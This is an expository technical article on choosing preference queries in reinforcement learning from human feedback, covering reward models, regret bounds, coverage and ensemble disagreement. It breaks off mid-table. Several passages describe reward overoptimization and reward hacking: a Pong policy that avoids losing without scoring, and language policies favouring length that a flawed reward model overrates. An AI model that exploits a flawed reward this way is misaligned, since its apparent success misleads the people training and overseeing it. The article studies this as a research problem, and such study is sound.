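# Choosing preference queries for the policy that training will produce

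## How preference queries train a policy

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a machine to act well when nobody can write down a formula for doing so. People pick the better of two short examples of the machine's behaviour. A program fits a scoring function to many such choices, and a training algorithm then changes the machine's behaviour so that it scores higher. Researchers have used the method on simulated robots, video games and language models. For language models, it is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) trace the idea to two independent papers of 2011. They treat RLHF as the wider term, since it also includes ratings, corrections and other feedback.

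Human attention is the main constraint, because a simulated robot can easily practise for thousands of hours, while a person needs several seconds to make each comparison. Much of the research is therefore about which comparisons to ask for, and that depends on how training later uses the answers.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as a sequence of steps. At each step the machine observes a *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$, and the environment moves to a new state. A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, uses a thermostat as an example. The state is the room temperature, the actions are turning the heater on and off, and the policy is the rule for choosing between them at each temperature. After each step the machine receives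 a number, the *reward*, which for the thermostat might be 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

The *return* is the sum of rewards along a run, usually with later rewards counting for less:

$$R = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t).$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, $J(\pi)$.

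A policy also determines which states come up at all. A thermostat that flips the heater at random will see freezing rooms and sweltering ones; a well-trained one sees almost nothing but rooms near the target. The *visitation distribution* records how often a policy reaches each state and action. With discounting, and for a task without a fixed end, it is

$$d^{\pi}(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid \pi),$$

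and the expected return is the average reward under it, divided by $1-\gamma$. Training changes the policy, so it changes this distribution too.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function by hand, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, where the reward would have to be some function of the robot's sensors. Christiano and colleagues instead learned the reward from comparisons, and most later work on control tasks follows their training loop.

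### One round of the loop

The policy acts first. It usually starts out random, so a simulated robot thrashes about. The program stores this behaviour and cuts it into *segments*, which are short stretches of states and actions. Christiano and colleagues showed people these segments as video clips of one to two seconds.

Next the program picks pairs of segments to show to an annotator. Each of these pairs is a *preference query*. The program picks only a few because a store of $N$ segments contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, too many to label, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out. For example, 1,000 segments make 499,500 pairs, and at four seconds each, a person would need more than 550 hours to label them all.

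The annotator marks one segment as better, marks the two as equally good, or declines to compare them. In the 2017 experiments, an answer of "equal" counted as half a vote for each segment, and declined pairs were left out of the data. Answers took three to five seconds on average, and human annotators answered 700 queries for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game.

In many experiments the annotator is a script instead of a person. The script has access to the benchmark's reward function and labels as preferred whichever segment earns more reward. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) describes versions of the script that make random mistakes or give extra weight to the end of a segment. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* instead uses a model that reads images and text as the annotator.

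A *reward model*, normally a neural network $\hat r(s,a)$, then learns to reproduce the answers. The policy trains on the predicted rewards, and its new behaviour supplies segments for the next round. Christiano and colleagues ran the policy, collected answers and fitted the reward model in parallel, so the policy kept training while people answered.

### From answers to rewards

The step from "this one is better" to a number needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Let $\hat R_1$ and $\hat R_2$ be the predicted rewards summed over the two segments. The probability that the annotator prefers the first is

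$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{\hat R_1}}{e^{\hat R_1} + e^{\hat R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat R_1 - \hat R_2)}}.$$

Equal sums give a probability of 0.5. A difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the gap between two players' Elo scores predicts how often the stronger one wins.

Fitting means adjusting $\hat r$ until the predicted probabilities match the recorded answers. The usual measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss,

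$$L(\hat r) = -\sum_{i} \left[\mu_i \log P_i + (1-\mu_i)\log(1-P_i)\right],$$

where $P_i$ is the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the first segment of pair $i$, and $\mu_i$ is 1 if the annotator did so, 0 if the annotator preferred the second, and 0.5 for a tie. Take a pair with a predicted difference of 1. If the annotator agrees with the prediction, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss; if the annotator disagrees, it adds 1.31. The pull on the reward difference is $P_i - \mu_i$, so the unexpected answer also pulls harder, 0.73 against 0.27. This is logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes.

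People also make mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random, however obvious the right choice is. This lowers the 0.73 to about 0.71 and caps every predicted probability at 0.95.

Only the difference between the two sums enters the formula, so comparisons fix rewards only up to a constant. Scores of 2 and 1 fit an answer as well as scores of 102 and 101. A learned reward therefore has meaning only through the comparisons and rankings it implies, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) state in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The unknown constant does no harm when all runs have the same length, because it adds the same amount to every policy's return. Christiano's team rescaled the predicted rewards to an average of zero and a fixed spread before training on them.

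### Training on old and new behaviour

Once there is a reward model, training the policy resembles ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the reward changes as new answers arrive. How an algorithm handles those changes depends on the data it learns from.

*On-policy* algorithms learn only from behaviour that the policy has just produced, and then discard it. Christiano's team chose them because they tolerate a changing reward, but they need a lot of new behaviour to learn from. *Off-policy* algorithms can learn from behaviour that earlier versions of the policy produced, which is stored in a *replay buffer*. Each entry in the buffer holds a state, the action taken, the next state and a reward.

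The rewards stored in the buffer become outdated whenever the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a widely used off-policy method, recomputes all of them after each update, leaving the stored states and actions unchanged.

An off-policy system keeps two buffers. The replay buffer holds everything the policy has done, recently or long ago, without human judgements. The preference buffer is much smaller and holds the pairs that annotators have judged. The system usually draws queries from the replay buffer and stores the annotators' answers in the preference buffer.

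### The same loop in language models

A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the annotator compares two responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which the prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking recent sources, and the annotator preferred the second answer.

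The standard setup is simpler than control in that each run lasts a single step and needs no discounting. As Lambert explains, this is because the prompts come from a fixed dataset and a response does not determine the next prompt. The visitation distribution is then the frequency of each prompt multiplied by the policy's probability for each response, and training can change only that probability. Conversations of several turns again involve longer sequences, as in control, because one reply affects what the user writes next.

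Training a language model also starts from a capable system, which a faulty reward model could ruin. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, typically the model as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the responses that the trained policy gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

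The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference model, and the reward model scores one of them higher by 1. The trained policy gives the higher-scoring response 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99% of the time with $\beta = 0.2$. The same answers from annotators can therefore lead to quite different behaviour, depending on how hard the developer optimizes.

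The number of rounds varies as well. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose recipe ChatGPT followed, in three sequential stages, with about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Meta documented five rounds of RLHF for Llama 2, and Lambert describes leading models in 2026 as going through many.

### Three decisions about every query

Active learning is a long-established area of machine learning that studies how to choose which examples to label, so as to learn more from fewer labels. In the textbook case, the set of unlabelled examples is fixed in advance. A preference learner has more control because, as Kaufmann and colleagues note, it influences what behaviour is generated as well as choosing which of it to have labelled. A designer has three decisions to make.

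The *query pool* is the set of pairs from which a selection rule can choose the next query. These pairs may come from the whole replay buffer, only the latest runs, or behaviour generated specially for the annotator.

Another is the *acquisition function*, which scores each pair in the pool so that the program can send the annotator the highest-scoring ones. Drawing pairs at random doesn't require one. Many acquisition functions measure uncertainty, such as how much several reward models' predictions of the answer differ. In the 2017 experiments, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it showed to people and used a score of this kind to choose among them.

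The designer must also decide how much weight to give each answer after collecting it. The loss above weights all answers equally, whether they concern the robot's earliest movements or its latest. Multiplying each term by a weight $w_i$ would let some answers count more than others, and the designer can change the weights between rounds without giving the annotator more work.

Papers often combine the choice of pool and the choice of score. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines a query selection scheme as the strategy that picks segment pairs from the replay buffer, which covers both. Separating them makes it easier to see why a method works, since applying a sophisticated score to a poor pool is very different from drawing at random from a good one.

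### Four distributions of behaviour

All three decisions raise the question of which behaviour the reward model should score accurately. Four distributions of behaviour are relevant, and they are rarely the same. A small task from Hu and colleagues illustrates them. A point moves around a square, up to one unit per step in each direction, and should get from a start to a goal as fast as possible. Suppose training is half done.

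| Distribution | In the navigation task | Can the designer sample it now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled data | Mostly aimless wandering near the start | Yes, from the preference buffer |
| Current policy | Crooked paths that get part of the way | Yes, by running the policy |
| Optimized policy | Whatever paths the finished training favours | No, training has not finished |
| Best possible policy | A straight line to the goal | No, the true reward is unknown |

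Earlier versions of the policy produced most of the labelled data, so the data lag behind the current policy. The labelled data also differ from the replay buffer as a whole because the acquisition function favoured some pairs over others. The current policy becomes the optimized policy only when training stops. The optimized policy does best on the *learned* reward, so it matches the best possible policy only if the reward model is right about the choices that matter.

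When Christiano and colleagues asked all their queries at the beginning of training, the policy went on to visit different states from those in the queries, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

Asking about the optimized policy's behaviour would be the natural remedy, if anyone could observe it in advance. Write $D$ for the answers so far and $\hat\pi_D$ for the policy that training on them would produce. The ideal score for a query $q$ is the improvement that its answer $y$ would bring:

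$$V(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\!\left[J\!\left(\hat\pi_{D \cup \{(q,y)\}}\right)\right] - J\!\left(\hat\pi_D\right).$$

Lee and colleagues call this quantity intractable because it averages over all trajectories the updated policy might follow. Even a crude estimate would need one training run for each possible answer to each candidate query, and a single Atari run took about a day in 2017. The true return $J$ is also unknown, so a designer would have to average over every reward function that still fits the answers.

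When a designer chooses a query, the optimized policy still depends on answers that nobody has given yet, including the answer to that query. If the designer is picking the tenth of 700 queries, another 690 answers will follow that one, and each can change the policy.

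## Which states the reward model must get right

We can't observe the optimized policy before training ends, but we can calculate where errors in the reward model can harm it. The goal is to minimize *regret*, the true return of the best possible policy minus that of the policy that training produces.

### The regret bound

Let $r$ be the true reward and $\hat r$ the learned one, and let $J$ and $\hat J$ be the corresponding returns. Call the best possible policy $\pi^*$ and the optimized policy $\hat\pi$. Adding and subtracting two learned returns splits the regret into three parts:

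$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \left[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\right] + \left[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi)\right] + \left[\hat J(\hat\pi) - J(\hat\pi)\right].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because $\hat\pi$ has the highest learned return of all policies. Leaving it out can only make the right-hand side larger. A return is the average reward under the visitation distribution divided by $1-\gamma$, so

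$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi^*}}[r-\hat r]}_{\text{undervaluing the best policy}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[\hat r-r]}_{\text{overvaluing the optimized policy}}\Big).$$

Suppose the reward model undervalues the best policy's behaviour by 0.01 per step on average and overvalues the optimized policy's by 0.02. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the regret is at most $0.03/0.1 = 0.3$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 10, so the regret is at most 3% of that maximum.

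If we know only that the average error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every policy, we get the looser bound $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The bound in *Generative OOD-regularized Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) has a reward-error term of the same form, plus terms for errors in a learned simulator. If training doesn't find the policy with the highest learned return, the shortfall in learned return adds to the regret.

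The bound also holds for language models if the regret includes the KL penalty. A policy's penalty is the same under the true and the learned reward, so the penalty cancels in both differences. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ becomes 1 because each run lasts a single step.

### What the bound leaves out

The current policy does not appear in the bound. Accurate rewards for the current policy's behavior help estimate how good that policy is, but they reduce the final regret only to the extent that the best policy or the optimized policy behaves the same way.

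Errors can also cancel. The two averages combine into one sum,

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\left(d^{\pi^*}(s,a)-d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\right)\left(r(s,a)-\hat r(s,a)\right),$$

in which an error counts only where one policy spends more time than the other. If both policies start by walking down the same corridor, the reward model can misjudge the corridor without adding anything to the bound. What matters is getting the rewards right where the two policies part ways.

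Annotators need to compare bad behaviour as well as good, because a reward model can be nearly right about the best policy and still produce a bad one. Suppose a robot can take a good, a middling or a bad route, with true returns of 1, 0.5 and 0. Annotators compare the good route with the middling one 1,000 times, and the bad route with the middling one once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the bad route wins that comparison with probability 0.38. If it wins, fitting pushes its score as high as the model allows, because no other comparison includes it, and the robot takes the bad route. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.38, however many more times people compare the other two.

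In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) constructed a problem with four actions and proved that the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons above one. This holds even though the fitted reward's error on the kinds of pairs that annotators compare shrinks towards zero as the answers accumulate.

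In the same problem, a pessimistic policy succeeded, with regret shrinking in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ comparisons. Pessimism means scoring each policy by the lowest return consistent with the answers. This score never exceeds the policy's true return as long as the true reward is among those consistent with the answers, so the regret bound depends only on how much the score undervalues the best policy. In the route example, the bad route appears in only one comparison, so its score is very low and the robot avoids it. More queries about that route would also solve the problem by showing that it is bad. Pessimism makes those queries unnecessary, but the robot would also avoid an excellent route that people had seen only once.

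Low error on the labelled data is therefore a weak guarantee. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error ensures low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions that allow high regret. It also shows that similar problems persist when training penalizes movement away from a reference model. For example, if the average error on the data is 0.001 and some behaviour makes up 0.1% of the data, the error on that behaviour can be as large as 1. An optimized policy that does nothing else would incur that error at every step.

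### Coverage and the number of labels

*Coverage* is how well the labelled data represent the behaviour of a policy of interest. The usual measure is the *concentrability coefficient*, the largest ratio between how often the policy reaches a state and action and how often the data contain it:

$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of the labelled data. A value of 1 means that the data match the policy exactly, and the value is infinite if the policy does something that never appears in the data.

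The coefficient converts error on the data into error on the policy's behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}|\hat r - r| \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\pi}}(\hat r-r)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{C\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu}(\hat r-r)^2}.$$

Squared error on the data is typically inversely proportional to the number of labels, so reaching a given error on the policy's behaviour can take $C$ times as many labels as it would if the data matched the policy. For example, if the best policy spends 20% of its time in a doorway that accounts for only 0.2% of the labelled steps, the ratio is 100. A thousand labelled steps would include about two in the doorway, compared with 200 if the data matched the policy. Getting 200 from the existing mix would take 100,000 labelled steps.

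The theory is similar when a learner observes rewards directly but cannot collect new runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard result that the required number of samples grows with $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed regret. If $C$ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better policy than the one that collected the data.

Comparisons are harder to learn from because each answer concerns the total reward of a whole segment. For example, suppose a robot goes left or right at each of two steps. Every query compares left-then-right with right-then-left, and annotators judge them equally good. Their answers are consistent with left being better at both steps, but also with right being better at both. Yet each action appears in half of the data at each step, so $C$ is only 2.

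*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proved that covering individual steps is not enough in general when annotators compare whole runs. The data must cover the runs themselves, and the ratio for runs can be far larger than the ratio for steps. If the ratio is 2 at each step, the ratio for a ten-step run can reach $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Comparing short segments should reduce this problem because fewer ratios are multiplied.

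Such ratios describe the worst case, in which seeing one behaviour reveals nothing about another. Reward models usually generalize better than that, so Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that accounts for the reward functions the model can represent. It starts with the error in the predicted reward difference between the policy of interest and a reference policy, and divides this by the typical error in the differences that annotators judged. The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can take across those reward functions, and the number of comparisons needed grows with its square. It is zero when the two policies coincide, since all errors then cancel. If reward depends only on distance to the goal, comparisons made in one room also help in another, so the coefficient can be small even where the density ratio is huge.

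Choosing queries well may not fix poor coverage if the pool stays the same. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) studied settings such as intensive care, where a learner has old records but cannot safely experiment. In their bound for queries drawn from stored runs, the reward-error term contains a coverage coefficient for the best policy. Uncertainty-based selection multiplies this term by at most 1, and random selection by exactly 1, so the bound for uncertainty-based selection is no worse but may be no better.

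### What happens as the policy moves

Experiments with language models have measured in detail how optimization takes a policy beyond where its reward model is accurate. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human annotators with a large "gold" reward model, which let them measure the true reward throughout training. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs, then optimized against these smaller models using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one that scores highest.

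The learned score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They called this *overoptimization*. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

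They attributed the fall mainly to the policy leaving the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Simple random noise in the scores would slow the improvement but could not reverse it. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, also analyse overoptimization as a distribution shift. They add that a reward model unable to represent the true reward may fail even with unlimited labels from the starting policy.

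More labels allow the policy to move further, but the benefit grows slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that optimization reached grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. If the gain followed that formula exactly, a 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

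Their theory explains why. If the labels carry no information about responses outside the data, a policy can do little better than pick the best response it has seen, and the best of $M$ random draws from a bell curve improves only as $\sqrt{\log M}$. The theory also suggests that the KL budget for optimization should grow as $\log M$, so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL.

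The proof assumes that the designer picks pairs without any information about their rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave open what happens when earlier answers guide later queries, as they do in active query selection. Their experiments reweighted or selected responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports reinforcement learning runs from one 8-billion-parameter starting model with 17 different reward models. Results dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different base model than the policy, or when its training prompts differed from those used in reinforcement learning. A reward model's benchmark accuracy is therefore not enough to determine how useful it will be for a particular policy.

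However, a reward model's accuracy need not decay during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model rewarded a 1.7-billion-parameter policy with its estimated probability that an answer was correct. An answer key made it possible to check all 25,600 samples in each run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps. In terms of the regret bound, the judge never overvalued the policy's behaviour on average. The runs were short and the questions had definite answers, so the result may not hold for longer runs or open-ended tasks.

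### A target that depends on the answers

The bound shows which behaviour matters, but the designer must choose queries even though later answers can change the optimized policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this a moving target.

In the route example, suppose there are 20 bad routes instead of one, each compared once with the middling route. Seven or eight of them will probably look better than they are. Once people correct the score of the highest-rated one, the policy switches to the next-highest. Designers have three main ways to deal with this.

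One option is to collect new preference labels as the policy changes, as the standard training loop does. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts that splitting training over a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with fresh labels for each, would add $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward. Four rounds instead of one would add about $1.4\beta d$, and going from four to 16 would add the same again. They assumed that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and that the distances from each round add up, but tested neither assumption over several rounds.

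Drawing queries from the policy's own behavior works well for correcting overvaluation, because training steers the policy toward whatever the reward model overrates, and annotators then see it. Undervaluation is harder to catch this way. If a noisy answer from an annotator leads the reward model to give the best route a low score, the policy avoids that route and produces no new examples of it for annotators to judge.

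*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives conditions under which it still works to draw queries from the policy that is optimal for the current reward. Its method compares runs of that policy with runs of a reference policy. An earlier method searches for the pair of policies whose difference is most uncertain. The 2025 method's regret stays within a constant factor of the earlier method's if both of its policies could still be optimal given the answers so far, and if the difference between them is nearly as uncertain as that of the most uncertain pair.

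Another option is to try to make the reward model accurate for all behaviour. Zhu and colleagues suggest querying the pair of actions whose difference in features is covered worst by the existing comparisons. If the reward model becomes accurate everywhere, both averages in the bound are small for any optimized policy. However, people then spend time comparing behaviour that no sensible policy would show, such as two ways for a walking robot to lie on its back.

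The remaining option is to forecast by working out which policies could still be optimal, then ask about those. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) shows why this can be enough in one-step problems. The set of actions that are optimal under at least one reward function in the model's class includes both the best action and the one with the highest learned reward. The largest error within this set therefore limits the regret, and errors on other actions do not matter. The set can shrink as answers arrive if the designer keeps only the reward functions that still fit them.

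Pace and colleagues argue for this approach. They cite earlier theory and experiments in which narrowing the set of candidate policies was more efficient than learning as much as possible about the reward function, and they reach the same conclusion for learning from stored data. But forecasting requires the designer to compute the candidates, which is difficult in large problems. The designer must also avoid discarding candidates too early, because if a few mistaken answers remove the best policy, later queries may never let people restore it.

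## Querying where reward models disagree

Because forecasting which policies could still be optimal is difficult, many designers have used a simpler rule, which is to ignore the policy and query pairs whose answer the reward model cannot yet predict. In the best-known version, they train several reward models and query pairs on which the models disagree.

### Disagreement and entropy

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the labelled pairs. They drew the pairs with replacement, so some appeared several times in a sample and others not at all. A designer can instead train every model on the same data but start each from different random weights. Either way, the models should make similar predictions about behaviour that resembles the labelled data, but may differ on other behaviour.

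When the time comes to ask $M$ queries, the program goes through four steps:

1. It draws a large batch of pairs at random from the query pool, for example $10M$ of them.
2. Each of the $K$ models predicts the probability $P_k$ that the annotator will prefer the first segment.
3. The program computes the variance of these predictions around their average $\bar P$:
$$u(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(P_k(q)-\bar P(q)\right)^2.$$
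4. It sends the $M$ pairs with the highest variance to the annotator, then refits all the models with the new answers.

*Entropy sampling* needs only one reward model. It picks the pairs whose answer the model is least sure of, using the score $H(P) = -P\log P-(1-P)\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the first option is preferred. The score peaks at 0.693 when $P = 0.5$. With several models, a designer can apply the score to their average prediction.

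| Predictions of three models | Variance | Entropy of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.107 | 0.693 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 | 0.325 |

When three reward models predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for a pair of segments, they cannot all be right, so the answer should correct at least some of them. When all three predict 0.5, the segments may be equally good, in which case another answer adds little. The entropy of the average prediction is the same for both pairs, but the variance is higher for the first. Models can also agree on 0.5 because they have learned nothing about some behaviour and give both segments roughly the same reward, and then only entropy sampling would pick the pair.

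Both scores depend mostly on which segment wins and little on the margin. If three models estimate the reward difference as 4, 6 and 8, they predict the same winner with near certainty, and the variance of their predicted probabilities is 0.00006. If they estimate it as −1, 0 and 1, the variance is 0.036, although their reward estimates are closer together. Margins matter to the policy when it has to weigh a large gain against a small risk.

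### Early tests

Christiano and colleagues tested their rule by replacing it with random queries and keeping the rest of the system the same, with a scripted annotator answering the queries. The results varied by task, and on some tasks choosing by disagreement made performance worse. They called the variance a crude approximation and wrote that queries should ideally be chosen by the expected value of information, which is the improvement $V(q)$ defined earlier, but they left that to future work.

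A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained policies for nine games, using examples of human play as well as comparisons. They found that choosing clips by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random and slowed the reward model's updates. They dropped the ensemble and chose clips at random, but did not publish scores comparing the two methods.

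The PEBBLE experiments were more favourable. Lee and colleagues compared random, disagreement and entropy sampling over ten runs each. On Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, disagreement and entropy sampling both beat random sampling with 1,400 queries. On Walker and Cheetah, which are simpler walking and running tasks, neither improved on random sampling. On robot-arm tasks, they made little difference for closing a drawer or opening a window but generally did better on the harder tasks. Careful selection probably adds little on easier tasks because almost any set of comparisons is enough to teach a simple reward.

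*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark from an overlapping team, also used Quadruped, comparing six selection schemes at 1,000 and 2,000 queries. Disagreement and entropy again did best. The top-scoring pairs may be near-copies of each other, so some of the schemes spread the queries out. Coverage sampling, which does only this, was no better than random and took longer. Schemes that filtered by uncertainty first and then spread out the remaining pairs did worse than uncertainty alone. Either near-copies did little harm, or the benchmark measured variety poorly. It used the distance between raw states, which can be large for reasons unrelated to walking well.

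### Comparisons from 2026

Recent results are also mixed. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained robots for several annotators with conflicting priorities. Entropy sampling gave only a modest gain over random selection, so the main experiments used random selection. The query pool contained only behaviour from an exploration phase before training, so neither method could show annotators what later policies did.

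The source of the uncertainty estimate also matters. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, learned rewards from stored robot data. Active selection beat random selection when the uncertainty came from separately trained networks, but not when it came from *dropout*, which imitates an ensemble by randomly switching off parts of one network. They scored queries by information gain instead of variance, but information gain also depends on how much the models' predictions differ.

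Zhou and Biyik also proposed a substitute for the ensemble. It tracks uncertainty about a small number of combinations of the network's weights, then samples as many reward models as needed without training each one. The method was at least as label-efficient as the ensemble and much faster.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) found that, on a dataset of human preferences between language-model responses, uncertainty sampling lagged behind the paper's own method at first but later caught up. A model trained on few answers probably estimates its own uncertainty poorly. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that random selection is also a strong baseline for language models that learn from comparisons of their own fresh responses.

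### A pool full of abandoned behaviour

The variance formula has no term for the policy. *UBP2* (2026) criticizes disagreement and entropy sampling for largely ignoring reward and for choosing only among the candidates the program happened to draw.

Suppose a replay buffer holds a million steps, and the policy has produced 20,000 of them since the last round of queries. New behaviour makes up 2% of the buffer, so one in 2,500 random pairs has two new segments. A program that draws 700 candidate pairs per round will find such a pair in about one round out of four. All the other candidates include older behaviour, much of which the policy may no longer produce.

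Choosing queries where reward models disagree can worsen the mismatch between the queries and the policy that training will produce. The models tend to disagree most about unusual movements with few labels, such as a robot's early thrashing, so people spend their time judging movements that the robot will never make again. Hu and colleagues argue that this mismatch explains why elaborate selection schemes often barely beat random choice.

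*UBP2* ranks pairs across the whole buffer and favours those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty. This makes it less likely to miss a rare but useful pair. However, pairs containing behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores low will rank low.

### Errors that all the models share

Disagreement cannot detect an error that every model makes. Write each prediction as $P_k = p + b + e_k$, where $p$ is the true probability, $b$ is an error common to all the models, and $e_k$ is model $k$'s own error. Subtracting the average prediction removes both $p$ and $b$, so

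$$u(q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(e_k-\bar e)^2.$$

If all three models predict 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1, the variance is zero and the program has no reason to ask.

Drawing a separate training set for each model only partly protects against shared errors. A set drawn with replacement contains any given pair about 63% of the time, so a wrong answer reaches all three models about a quarter of the time. The models also usually share an architecture, so they may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

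Language models also share their *pretraining*, the first stage of training, on general text. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared reward models that came from the same pretraining run with others that did not. Models from the same run also overrated the response that one of them scored highest, while models from other runs scored it significantly lower. An ensemble whose members differ only in their later training can therefore show little disagreement about the responses that optimization will favour. In the regret bound, overrating these responses is the error that overvalues the optimized policy.

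*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the problem in judge models, which grade other models' responses. Two judges trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, differing only in their random seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge counted as adding only 0.11 of an independent judge. In a separate test, removing one group of judges with similar errors corrected the majority's answer on 150 of the 319 items it had gotten wrong.

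High disagreement also doesn't always indicate an important gap in knowledge. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that high-disagreement prompts may just be longer or lead to wordier responses. It therefore recommends comparing them with both random prompts and prompts of matched length, although its pilot included only the random comparison.

### Questions that people cannot answer

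Pairs on which reward models disagree are often hard for people to judge too. Christiano's team warned its contractors to expect to answer "can't tell" often in one task because the pendulum would be off the side of the screen. The system discards pairs that get this answer, so the models learn nothing from them and disagree as much as before, and the system may pick a nearly identical pair next time.

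Close pairs also produce more wrong answers. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator picks the worse segment 45% of the time when the true reward difference is 0.2, but only 5% of the time when it is 3.

*B-Pref* tests learning methods with six scripted annotators, five of which are imperfect in some way:

| Annotator | Behaviour |
| --- | --- |
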